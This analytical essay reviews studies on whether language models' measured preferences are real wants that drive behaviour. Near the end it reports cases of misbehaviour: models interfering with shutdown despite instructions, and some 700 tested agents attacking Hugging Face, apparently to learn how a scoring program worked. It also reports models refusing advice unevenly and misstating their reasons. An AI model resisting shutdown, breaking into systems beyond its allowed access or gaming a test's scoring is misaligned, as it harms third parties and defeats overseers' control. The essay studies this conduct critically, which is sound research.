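Later studies vary the method. In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) asked about each of the 10,296 pairs of 144 scenarios ten times. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) used 12,500 comparisons among 500 items and gave every item the same variance.

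Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models. The more capable ones had stronger preferences, a single utility function described their choices better, and they chose in cycles less often. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with 25% if the choices were random. The researchers concluded that value systems emerge in language models as they grow. But these are stated preferences, because the models don't receive the outcomes they choose.

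### Wording and position

The procedure has no option for indifference or for outcomes the model can't compare. If a model answers "A" to a pair in both orders, pooling the orders gives 50%, the same as choosing at random, and the fitted model treats the two outcomes as equally good. That may be right if the language model defaults to "A" when it has no preference. But in a case study in *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025), high-level findings from *Utility Engineering* did not replicate once the model could also choose indifference.

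In their main experiments, they gave five models 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They either reversed the scale, so that it ran from "not at all important" to "very important", or asked for the answer's words as well as its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries. If we used only one format, we could therefore be badly wrong about which country's opinions a model shares. But rating an opinion is a different task from choosing between two outcomes, so this result alone doesn't refute the findings about pairs.

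Buchanan and Foster (2026) ran a cleaner test for pairs in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*. They had 12 models choose between two investments, each labelled with a letter and described only by its expected return and the standard deviation of that return, a measure of risk. Sometimes both letters stood for the same investment, so an unbiased model would pick each letter half the time. On an index where 1 means the model treated the two letters equally, three models scored 0.000 and the best scored 0.836.

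The models did much better when the investments differed. After correcting for position, Buchanan and Foster found that every model favoured an investment with a higher return and lower risk over one that was worse in both respects. Transitivity scores ranged from 0.857 to 1.000. Position seems to be mostly a tie-breaker here, which is harmless when the two options are identical.

The strength of the models' preferences was less stable than their order. Under the Bradley–Terry model, extended to three options, a language model that picks x twice as often as y should keep doing so when we add a third option. But adding an investment that was clearly worse than one of the other two changed the odds of picking one of those two over the other. On an index where 1 means no change, the language models scored between 0.122 and 0.920. So we can trust the order of a language model's fitted utilities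 more than the gaps between them.

Buchanan and Foster also estimated how much each model dislikes risk, using the utility function

V = return − β × (standard deviation² + return²).

All 12 models were risk averse, with β between about 0.003 and 0.011. A safe investment with a return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10% has a value of 5 − 125β, and a risky one with a return of 8% and a standard deviation of 25% has a value of 8 − 689β, so the risky one is better if β is below about 0.0053. Qwen 3 (8B), with a β of 0.003, would usually choose the risky investment, and Ministral 3 (8B), with a β of 0.011, would usually choose the safe one. Someone who asks a model to invest for her without saying how much risk she wants will therefore get a portfolio that depends on which model she uses.

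### Choosing a task and then doing it

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, wanted something to depend on the choice. They made 20 models from ten developers start work on whatever they picked, in three experiments:

- A model chose between a shorter list and one twice as long, and then worked through it. Three kinds of list were tedious (converting temperatures, sorting words and writing Roman numerals) and three were creative (writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms).
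- A model chose which of two questions to answer, from a set of 200. Of these, 180 came from the website Quora. For the other 20, the researchers let models write about anything they liked, and had a model invent questions that would prompt such writing. They call these "leisure" questions.
- A model chose between two tasks from GDPval, a collection of professional work that OpenAI assembled, and began the one it chose. The researchers cut it off after 300 tokens, without having warned it.

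Models usually chose the shorter list more often for tedious work than for creative work of the same length. The difference was larger in more capable models, though this trend was not statistically significant among the nine that answered without reasoning first. Nearly every model favoured leisure questions most. All 20 models avoided requests for product recommendations and ethical judgements, and questions whose honest answer the asker would not want to hear.

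Wang and colleagues call the first result tedium aversion, but a different desire and belief could also explain it. Only the tedious tasks have right answers, so a model that wanted to avoid mistakes, and believed it makes more of them in longer lists, would choose the shorter list of temperatures but might still write more metaphors. We could test this by telling the model that a program will correct any errors, which removes the risk but leaves the work repetitive. The leisure result has a similar weakness. Only the leisure questions in this set were written by a machine, so the models may like something about how those questions are phrased.

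To measure coherence, the researchers counted how often three choices formed a cycle. They paired each question with only nine others, one from each of the other categories, so the 200 questions fell into 20 separate groups of ten. The choices therefore provide no direct evidence of how questions in different groups rank against each other. Within the groups, more capable models tended to have fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship).

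Position bias accounts for part of this. Wang and colleagues measured it on the Elo scale used to rate chess players, where a bias of 200 means that a model picks the favoured position about 76% of the time when the options are equally attractive. Llama 3.3 70B had a bias of 964 on the occupational tasks, or odds of 257 to 1 in favour of the first option. The researchers randomised the order of the options, so a model that always picks the first one is choosing between the tasks at random. About a quarter of its triples will be cycles, even though it has no circular preference about the tasks.

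Without the models that had a bias of 200 or more, the correlation for questions weakened to −0.60 across 14 models. It was still significant (p = 0.02), but a correlation based only on the models' ranks was not (−0.43, p = 0.13). For occupational tasks, the correlation across the remaining 13 models was −0.25 (p = 0.42). With 13 models, only a correlation stronger than about 0.55 would be significant, so this result doesn't rule out a trend.

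Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered figures, because a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. That is a good reason if we are worried that someone could exploit the model through a series of trades, but not if we want to know whether the model ranks the tasks. The man who always took the top file from the pile had no ranking of the candidates, and he would not gain one just by ceasing to favour the top file. The strength of the models' preferences, which the researchers calculated after removing position bias, is better evidence. It rose with capability, both for questions (r = 0.51) and for occupational tasks (r = 0.55).

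### One ordering or several

Even a model whose choices contain few cycles might have more than one ordering. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, looked for signs of this in seven models whose weights anyone can download. In each of four tasks, the models compared 50 items, choosing the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should hit, the city with more people, or the isotope with the longer half-life. Each model saw every pair repeatedly, in four wordings and both orders.

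The test uses strong stochastic transitivity, which holds for any single ordering with independent, identically distributed noise. It has four steps:

1. Rank the items by how often the model picks them.
2. Take three items in that order, x, y and z, and find how far the probability of picking x over z falls short of the larger of the other two. If the model picks x over y 75% of the time, y over z 67% and x over z 60%, the shortfall is 0.15. If it picks x over z 80% of the time, there is no shortfall. Average this over all triples.
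3. Simulate a chooser with a single ordering, whose probability of picking one item over another depends only on the gap between their scores. This chooser will also have some shortfall by chance.
4. Compare the model's average shortfall with the simulated ones.

In nearly every combination of model and task, the observed shortfall was too large to be due to chance. It remained significant when Chawla and colleagues analysed each combination of wording and order separately. In one case, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, the executive before an old woman, and the old woman before the athlete.

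Their claim that no single utility could explain this, "however noisy", is too strong. The Thurstonian model in *Utility Engineering* lets the noise differ between outcomes. Suppose x, y and z have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and variances of 15.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The model then predicts that x is chosen over y 60% of the time, y over z 84% and x over z 69%. The shortfall is 0.15 (0.84 minus 0.69), though there is only one ordering. But if the cycle among the athlete, the executive and the old woman is not due to chance, unequal noise can't explain it. With independent normal noise, the outcome with the higher average is always chosen more than half the time, so majority choices can't form a cycle.

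Chawla and colleagues propose that a model draws one of several orderings each time it chooses, like the woman whose ranking of drinks depended on her mood. They fitted up to five orderings, plus some chance of choosing at random, and calculated an effective number of orderings that accounts for how often the model uses each one. For the human answers to the car dilemmas, the weights were 59%, 26% and 15%, which gives an effective number of 2.57, compared with 3 if the weights were equal. The most common human ordering favours protecting children and pregnant women, and the next favours protecting doctors and executives.

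The effective number of orderings ranged from 1 to almost 5, and was 1.00 in eight of the 28 combinations of model and task. One ordering was enough for Google's Gemma 4 31B on every task except jokes (3.12), and for the older Gemma 3 12B on every task except the car dilemmas (1.93). Yet all eight combinations at 1.00 failed the test of strong stochastic transitivity when wording and order were fixed, so something other than a mixture of orderings must explain at least some of these failures. The noise may be correlated between similar items, and Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish this from several orderings.

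To check that the extra orderings weren't fitting noise, the researchers hid a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted the choices on those pairs from the rest. The mixture usually predicted at least as well as a single ordering. It helped most with the car dilemmas and half-lives, and little or not at all with cities and jokes. But OLMo 3 7B had an effective number of 4.86 for cities, so a high effective number isn't enough to show that the orderings are real.

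The city task also shows that an ordering need not be a preference. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third out of 50 cities in two orderings with a combined weight of 41%, and forty-first in its most common ordering. These orderings conflict because the model is confused about a fact. Conflicting beliefs can also lead a model to give conflicting answers about whom to sacrifice, though we can reasonably suspect in that case that it has absorbed conflicting values.

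A model can have several orderings and still rarely choose in cycles. Suppose a model choosing whom to save ranks a child above a nurse and a nurse above an executive 95% of the time, and puts the executive first the other 5%. It always picks the child over the nurse, and picks each of them over the executive 95% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires it to pick the child over the executive every time, so with enough repetitions we would detect the second ordering. But if we asked about each pair once, we would see a cycle only about 5% of the time (1 × 0.95 × 0.05).

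If the two orderings had weights of 60% and 40%, we would see a cycle 24% of the time, almost as often as if a coin flip decided each choice. The low rates in *Utility Engineering* therefore limit how evenly the largest models can be divided between the two orderings, at least about those outcomes. Chawla and colleagues tested much smaller models and often gave them harder comparisons. Cycles can become rarer as models improve even if none of the models has exactly one ordering.

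### Better versions of the same outcome

If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this with outcomes from *Utility Engineering*. For each outcome, a language model wrote three better and three worse versions, making a ladder of seven steps. After checks by people and by another model, 100 ladders remained. The researchers then compared every step with 30 other statements, 20 times each. A coherent model should never be less likely to choose a higher step than a lower one over the same statement.

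On average, models in 16 configurations met this condition only 59.5% of the time. Yet when they compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time. So they could tell which version was better, but their other choices often conflicted with that judgement.

The scores did not rise steadily with size. In OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, the middle model did best, and reasoning before answering helped all three:

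| | Nano | Mini | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 25.3% | 54.1% | 41.3% |
| With reasoning | 58.2% | 74.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning didn't help every model. GLM-4.5's score fell from 79.5% to 70.7%.

Under this condition, a model fails if its chance of choosing the ladder dips from 50% to 45% at a single step, but passes if the chance never changes, so a model that always rejected the ladder would score 100%. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, 80.1%, but its choices hardly changed from step to step on average, and only 58% of its sequences showed a statistically clear trend, so its high score may partly reflect indifference to the improvements. On a more forgiving measure, steadily rising curves fitted the models' choices well, with an average R² of 0.932 out of 1. Most models respond to the improvements in roughly the right way, with reversals at some steps.

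That helps to explain a seemingly conflicting result. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) found an average correlation of 0.9998 between how many people or animals an outcome saved and its fitted utility. A fitted utility combines many comparisons, so local reversals can cancel out. Comparing 100 lives with 10 is also easier than comparing two descriptions of religious freedom, and religion was one of the areas where the ladders gave the worst results. The correlation doesn't show whether such utilities motivate a model to do anything.

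### Asking for the probability as well

The studies so far mostly describe outcomes as certain. In a medical decision, the model's choice also depends on how likely it thinks the illness is, the same difficulty we had with Anna and Ben. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) therefore asked models for probabilities and decisions separately. The cases involved heart disease, diabetes, feverish children and crying infants. In one conversation the model estimated the chance of a particular diagnosis, and in another it had to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision.

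They used these answers to work out the loss each model seems to assign to a false alarm, a missed case and a deferral. Suppose these losses are 1, 4 and 0.5. If the probability of illness is *p*, the expected loss is 1 − *p* for diagnosing it, 4*p* for ruling it out and 0.5 for deferring. The model should rule out the illness if *p* is below 0.125, diagnose it if *p* is above 0.5, and defer in between. If we know the probabilities, we can infer the losses from where the model switches. Yamin and colleagues allowed for noise in the decisions, so they could estimate the losses only relative to one another.

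The models were also asked what costs they would use. The table shows how often each set of costs, combined with the relevant probabilities, implied the decision the model made.

| Model | Costs it reported | Costs fitted to its decisions | Fitted costs, when told its own probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% | 87% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% | 85% |
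| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 73% | 95% |

Asking the models about costs for a specific case didn't help much, with matches between 28% and 60%. So the models describe their own trade-offs poorly, although the comparison favours the fitted costs, because Yamin and colleagues chose them to fit these decisions. Some models also deferred almost every time in some settings. A very low cost of deferring will match such decisions, but we learn little from it about how the model weighs the two kinds of error.

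The last column comes from a further experiment, in which the researchers put the model's own estimate into the prompt before it decided. The model then deferred less and diagnosed more decisively, as if deferring now carried a larger penalty. Adding the estimate should have made no difference if the model had already been using it, so either the number it gave was not the one it had been acting on, or mentioning a number changed how it weighed the outcomes.

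The difference matters because an error in the probability leads us to misjudge how bad the model treats each mistake as being. Suppose a model is equally inclined to diagnose an illness and to rule it out when it reports a probability of 20%. We would infer that it treats a missed case as four times as bad as a false alarm. If it was acting on 50%, it treats them as equally bad. Yamin and colleagues found that random errors in the reported probabilities made little difference. Averaging five reports, for example, changed the inferred ratios by less than 2%. But averaging can't correct a consistent error, such as always reporting 20% while acting on 50%.

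They then tried to change beliefs and costs one at a time. When they told a model which costs to use, they could predict the benefit fairly well by changing only its costs (r = 0.56). The prediction was much better (r = 0.91) when they used the costs the model actually adopted, because it often moved only part of the way to the stated costs, or past them. When they gave it accurate probabilities, changing only its beliefs predicted the benefit slightly worse than chance (r = −0.26). They had to refit its costs as well to get good predictions (r = 0.75). Telling Anna and Ben the same probability was enough to separate them, but we can't assume that stating a probability to one of these models leaves its other reasons for acting unchanged.

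## Do a language model's measured preferences explain what it does?

Suppose a man always says, when asked, that he would rather his town built a library than a swimming pool. His preference is stable, but he may never sign a petition or donate money for the library. On the action-based theory, he wants the library only if he is disposed to do what he thinks would help get it built. Similarly, if a language model's choices fit a single ranking, we can predict what it will pick from the next pair, but we don't yet know whether the ranking affects how it writes an essay or advises a user.

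### Offering a model what it prefers

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman offered models outcomes the models preferred as a reward for good work. They first had seven models choose one outcome from each of many pairs, such as saving people of various religions or countries, saving animals, or enacting political policies. They fitted a ranking to each model's choices in each area, and the rankings predicted 94% of the choices not used in the fitting.

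They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Each model did each job twice, once for an outcome from the top third of its ranking and once for an outcome from the bottom third. For example, it might write one essay to save 60 people and another on the same topic to save a single cockroach. Three other language models then judged which piece was better, without knowing which outcome each was written for.

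The researchers also ran three comparisons in which they changed something else about the prompt. The table leaves out ties.

| Difference between the two prompts | Entry we are counting | Share of wins |
|---|---|---|
| the model ranks the promised outcome high or low | high | 51.2% |
| an appeal to try as hard as possible, or no appeal | appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist" or "a skilled essayist" | world-class | 61.2% |
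| a harmful outcome, or no outcome at all | harmful | 40.5% |

The models wrote better when prompted to, and worse when success would have led to something harmful. But the quality of their writing was about the same whether success would lead to an outcome they ranked high or one they ranked low. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a coherent ranking is no evidence that the preferences in it motivate a model to do anything besides rank outcomes.

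### What a null result can show

Finding no effect tells us something only if the experiment could have found one. The judges could detect differences in quality, since they noticed the effect of the appeal, which improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. The models could do better than they did with the plain prompt, because the appeal beat it, yet a highly ranked outcome won only 48.6% of comparisons with that same prompt. The models also didn't ignore the sentence about the sponsor, because harmful outcomes made a difference. Letting the models reason before they wrote their essays didn't help either.

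The experiment was much better at detecting an average effect than an effect in any one model. The judges picked a winner in only 3,865 of 8,400 pairs and declared the rest ties, which left about 138 decided pairs for each combination of model and task. After correcting for 28 separate tests, a highly ranked outcome would have had to win about 63% of those pairs to count as a success. No combination reached that threshold, but a true win rate of 56% would probably have gone undetected. Across all the models, the 95% confidence interval for the average win rate runs only from 48.7% to 53.6%, so if offering preferred outcomes has any effect on average, it is small.

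If the models really wanted the outcomes they ranked higher, we might expect a larger effect when the two outcomes were further apart in the ranking. The effect showed no reliable trend over the whole range, but it was larger in the tenth of pairs with the largest gaps, where the preferred outcome got 57.3% of the wins. Ackerman traces this to the political policies, where the models seem to have written worse for policies they disliked, not better for those they liked.

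A model might also want the outcome but lack a belief it needs to act on that desire. Suppose that working harder would raise its chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.6. If saving 60 people has a utility of 10, the extra work is worth (0.6 − 0.4) × 10 = 2 to the model. But if it thinks its chance is 0.5 whatever it does, the extra work is worth nothing to it, however much it wants to save them. Likewise, the people in the burning theatre wanted to get out but didn't know about the door. We could test this by telling the model that judges reliably prefer entries whose authors took more care.

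The models may also have suspected that the sponsor was invented. Ackerman doubts this, because the harmful outcomes appeared in the same kind of prompt and changed the models' work. He adds that in their written reasoning, the models took the offer at face value much more often than they questioned it. This second argument seems stronger to me, because a model might refuse to put its best work into a harmful cause even in a story it knows is made up.

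It is also possible that the developers' training has made the models do good work whoever benefits. A preference might then still affect behaviour where the training has less influence, which we could check by testing models before they have been trained as assistants. It would also help to test people. If human translators work equally hard for a charity they love and one they merely tolerate, the same result in models wouldn't show that they differ from us.

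The harmful outcomes are my main reason to doubt the conclusion. A model that does worse work when success would lead to something terrible seems to be acting on a preference. Zhou and Ackerman chose these outcomes because training had probably taught models to avoid them, not because of how a model ranked them. Many of the low-ranked outcomes were small goods, such as saving one jellyfish, which give a model no reason to write a bad essay. So the models do seem to respond to some outcomes, though they don't try harder for a large good than for a small one.

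### Choosing a task

Other evidence suggests that models do act on their preferences. In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), models rated how motivated they were to do various tasks. In separate sessions, they chose between two of the tasks and then had to do the one they chose. When a model chose the same task both times it was given a pair, it had rated that task about 12 points higher on average than the other. When its choice changed, the ratings did not differ significantly.

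This is good evidence that the ratings mean something, since the model couldn't see its earlier answers when it chose. But it doesn't contradict Zhou and Ackerman, who kept the task the same and changed only what success would bring. Ackerman also suggests that when a model says how much it would like to do a task, it may be predicting how well it would do it. A model that is good at algebra and bad at limericks might then rate algebra higher and choose it, without caring about either. To distinguish preference from predicted performance, we would need to take tasks the model does equally well and see whether it puts more work into those it rates higher.

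### Advice, refusals and test scores

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) looked for preferences in how models treat users. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. They had five unnamed models compare 72 possible donation recipients, then asked the models for advice on behalf of a user who wanted to give money away.

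The models recommended the recipients they preferred. The correlation between their preferences and their advice was at least 0.94 in every model when they chose between pairs of recipients, and between 0.80 and 0.91 when they divided an imaginary $100,000 among 36 recipients. This matters to users, who didn't ask for the model's own preferences and may not know they are getting them. But the correlation is weak evidence that a model wants anything, because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I give to?" are nearly the same question.

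The models also more often refused to give advice when the choice involved recipients they ranked lower. This result is more interesting because nobody had asked them to treat the recipients differently. But the preference may not have caused the refusals. If a charity is controversial, a model may both rank it low and avoid giving advice about it.

The reasons the models gave for refusing also varied with the recipient. When three of the models refused to advise on the recipients they liked most, they nearly always said that donating was a personal decision. For the recipients they liked least, they gave that reason only 51–61% of the time, and often said they had to stay neutral. The request was otherwise the same, so we shouldn't assume that the reason a model gives is why it refused.

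Slama and colleagues then gave the models a reading test in which correct answers would supposedly win money for one of the recipients. Two models did slightly better when they preferred the recipient, one tended to do slightly worse, and two showed no clear pattern. In the clearest case, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred. On longer tasks that involved using a computer, the recipient made no significant difference to any model, although the researchers say they had too little data to detect a small effect.

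They suggest two explanations. The effect of training models to be helpful may outweigh any effect of their preferences, or the preferences may be only associations between words, learned from text, that never worked as goals. If the first explanation is right, preferences should affect performance more in models that have had less helpfulness training, whereas if the second is right, less training should make little difference.

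### Answers and games

To find out whether people are generous, an economist might ask them to divide some money, then see whether they share in a game where sharing leaves them with less. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) took this approach with three language models, using 15 sets of standard and new questions about sharing, inequality and the environment, and three games on the same topics.

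In one of the games, each of two players gets 10 tokens a round and decides how many to contribute. Suppose that every token a player contributes returns 0.6 to her and 0.8 to her partner. She loses 0.4 and her partner gains 0.8. If she gives a weight of *a* to her partner's payoff and 1 − *a* to her own, and cares about nothing else, she should contribute when

0.8 × *a* > 0.4 × (1 − *a*), or equivalently *a* > 1/3.

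The models' answers to the questions implied that *a* was about 1/2, at which they should have contributed everything, but their play implied a value close to 0, at which they should have contributed nothing. They also gave the environment less weight in the games than in their answers. Across all three games, they earned more for themselves than their answers implied they would.

Fear of being cheated and poor planning are both unlikely to explain the gap. With people, we would look for an explanation in their beliefs, since a generous player may keep her tokens because she expects her partner to cheat. But Abels and colleagues told the models exactly what rule the partner would follow. The gap also remained in the last round, when there was no future to plan for.

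The models' play was fairly predictable. In a further experiment, the researchers told the models what to value, such as only their own earnings or only the environment. They then described each model's play in one game by a set of wants and a few habits of choosing, such as repeating the last move or looking only one round ahead. The same description, unadjusted, usually predicted the model's moves in another game at least as well as assuming that the model followed its instructions perfectly.

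These results suggest that a measured preference can help predict what a model does, provided we measure it in a similar situation. They don't show that the models are secretly selfish, because a question about sharing may prompt a model to answer as a decent person would, while a game with tokens may prompt it to play to win, as players usually do. Abels and colleagues used only one description of each game, so we can't tell how much the results depend on the wording. They also acknowledge that their method can't uniquely separate what a model wants from how it chooses. For example, a model may contribute little because it doesn't care about its partner, or because it doesn't look far enough ahead to see what it would gain by contributing more.

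### A preference inside the model

If a model has wants that cause its behaviour, we might hope to find them in its internal activity and change its behaviour by changing them. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, tried this with two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They had each model choose between pairs of tasks from a set of 6,000 and used the choices to fit a utility to every task. They then trained a *linear probe*, a simple formula, to predict these utilities from the model's internal activity as it finished reading a task. The probe gives a weight to each number in that activity, and the researchers call the list of weights the *preference vector*. On new tasks, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with Gemma's utilities and 0.94 with Qwen's.

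A probe could do well just by detecting what a task is about, so Gilg and colleagues changed what the model preferred while keeping the task the same. When Gemma acted as its usual helpful assistant, the probe scored harmful tasks 4.52 points lower than their harmless versions. When a prompt told Gemma to play an evil character, the probe scored the harmful tasks 1.15 points higher. The researchers trained a similar probe on a program that only represents the content of a text, and that probe scored harmful tasks lower in both cases.

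They then added the preference vector to Gemma's activity for one of two tasks and subtracted it from the activity for the other. At the strongest setting they report, Gemma picked the boosted task about 99% of the time, and about 1% of the time when they reversed the signs. Adding a random vector of the same size had no effect. This is much stronger evidence that Gemma uses the preference vector than Arghal and colleagues had that their model uses the map of the grid they found.

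But the method didn't have a comparable effect on Qwen. Even in Gemma, it isn't clear that the vector represents wanting, because the same probe gives different scores to true and false statements. Perhaps the model prefers saying true things, or perhaps the vector represents a more general kind of approval that covers both what the model accepts as true and what it is inclined to do. In that second case, we couldn't treat it as a want that is separate from the model's beliefs.

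It is also unknown whether the vector affects how hard the model works. One could test this by combining this method with Zhou and Ackerman's, boosting the vector on the words that describe the sponsor's promise and checking whether the essay improves. If it did, the null result would seem more likely to mean that the model didn't connect the outcome with its work than that it didn't want anything. If it didn't, the vector might control what Gemma picks without motivating it to work harder.

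### Instructions, imitation and roles

The simplest rival explanation is that a model does what the prompt asks. It gives a sensible answer when asked which outcome it prefers, writes an essay when asked for one, and tries harder when asked to. This explanation fits most of what Zhou and Ackerman found, but not all of the other evidence. Slama and colleagues asked for the same kind of advice about every recipient, and the models still refused more often for some than for others. Gilg and colleagues could make Gemma choose a task that went against the instructions for the character it was playing.

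A model that follows instructions can still have wants, at least on the action-based theory. If it reliably does whatever it believes the user has asked for, it has a disposition that we could call a want. We would then explain differences in its behaviour mostly by differences in what it believes the user is asking for.

Models may also be imitating people's choices. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, told two older models, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5, about two invented currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. In one study, they said that people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, so people must have liked Tenits better. In another, they said that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, which shows only that people like having more money. They then asked the models to choose between 10 Tenits for certain and a coin toss between 10 Tenits and 10 Tanas, and repeated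 the question with 10 Tanas as the certain option. The models favoured Tenits about as strongly when people's choices revealed no liking for them as when they did.

The models copied people's attitudes to risk as well. When the researchers described an experiment in which people disliked losses, Qwen gave losses about 1.74 times as much weight as gains. When they said people had sought gains, the figure fell to about 0.94. The results were similar whether the experiment had 43 participants or 10,583.

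If we had seen only the choices between currencies, we might have fitted a utility function and concluded that the models liked Tenits. So some measured preferences may be copies of choices that people have made. These experiments don't show how many, because the researchers put the human choices in the prompt, and a model learns differently from its training text. Copying also became rarer when it cost more. In the first study, it fell from 37.5% of sessions when it was free to 17% when it would have cost half the expected winnings.

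Where a preference came from doesn't determine whether it is a want. People pick up many of their tastes from others and then act on them for years. But we have no reason to expect the taste for Tenits to outlast the prompt, which counts against calling it a want.

A model may also have the preferences of whatever character it is playing. Gilg and colleagues found some evidence that different characters use the same internal machinery. The evil character's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the assistant's, yet the probe trained on the assistant predicted them with a correlation of 0.24. Boosting the vector also changed the choices of all six characters they tried in Gemma. In the conference abstract of *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, they called the representation "largely shared across personas", but in the revised paper they claim only that some information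 carries over. The weaker claim is better supported, because a probe trained on Qwen's usual assistant was almost useless for a sadistic character they had created by further training, and a probe trained on that character was almost useless for the assistant.

If preferences belong to the characters a model plays, measuring the usual assistant's preferences won't let us predict what the model will do when a prompt has it play someone else. A single character's preferences may also change with the setting. When Abels and colleagues told models to care only about the environment, the weight on the environment inferred from the models' play was 0.99 in one game and 0.42 in another.

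These explanations can all be true at once. A model may have learned from human writing how a helpful assistant behaves, and a helpful assistant follows instructions. To find out which one matters in a particular case, we need to change one thing for which the explanations predict different results.

### Did the models want to keep running?

In 2025, Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave models simple maths problems and warned them that their computer would shut down before they had finished. Some models, including OpenAI's o3, interfered with the shutdown in some runs, even when the instructions told them to allow it. Palisade described this as resistance to shutdown, and many people took it to mean that the models wanted to survive. Palisade suggested that training on maths and programming might have rewarded the models for getting round obstacles.

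Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro in "Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?" (2025). They read the model's reasoning, which suggested that it treated finishing the problems as its main job. When they changed the instructions to state that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems, Gemini stopped interfering, and so did OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

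We can see why this helps by writing the model's choice as a sum. Suppose it gives a value of 1 to doing what the user most wants, and a value of *s* to continuing to run. Let *q* be its credence that the user most wants it to allow the shutdown. Allowing the shutdown is then worth *q*, and interfering is worth (1 − *q*) + *s*. So the model interferes if

*q* < (1 + *s*) ÷ 2.

A model that doesn't care about survival (*s* = 0) will interfere if *q* is below 0.5, and a model for which *s* is 0.4 will interfere if *q* is below 0.7. If we see a model interfere after ambiguous instructions, we can't tell whether it misunderstood what the user wanted or cared about continuing to run. Clearer instructions raise *q* to nearly 1 but don't change what a shutdown would do to the model, so *s* should stay the same. If the models had wanted to survive more than they wanted to do what the user asked,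 they would have gone on interfering.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda therefore showed that we can explain the original behaviour without assuming that the models wanted to survive. But their result is compatible with any *s* below 1, so the models may have had a weaker desire to survive that clear instructions overrode. The new wording may also have done more than correct a belief. Yamin and colleagues found that telling a model a probability could change how it weighed outcomes, and a firmer instruction may likewise make a model give more weight to obeying.

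We could look for a weaker desire to survive by keeping the instructions fixed and changing what the model believes a shutdown would mean for it. Palisade's later paper, "Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models" (2025), includes such variations. Some models interfered with shutdown despite explicit instructions not to, and how often they did depended on how clear the instruction was and how strongly the prompt suggested self-preservation. The effect of self-preservation language is some evidence that *s* is above zero. But telling a model that it will never run again may also remind it of stories in which machines fight for their lives, and the model may then be imitating those machines.

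### A motive inferred after the fact

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation in August. It reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR thought the agents' main motive seemed to be to understand how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers.

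METR considered the agents' reasoning and how they worked together, as well as what they did. This is much better than a record of the attack alone, because agents with either motive might have broken into the same company. What the agents wrote to themselves and each other can help show what they were looking for.

METR was right to say only that this "seemed" to be the main motive. The two motives are hard to separate, since an agent might want to understand the scoring program, or want the answers, in order to score higher. The reasons agents write down may also be wrong, as the excuses in Slama and colleagues' study suggest. And if 700 agents gave the same reason, that wouldn't be 700 independent pieces of evidence, because they could have picked it up from each other's messages. About 500 agents didn't join, so it can't be a motive that every agent had and acted on.

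A stronger test would change what the agents believe, as Rajamanoharan and Nanda did. In a sealed simulation, researchers could tell some agents exactly how the scoring program works and leave others to guess. If the agents attacked to learn how the program works, those who already knew should have much less reason to attack. If they attacked to get the answers, this knowledge should make much less difference.
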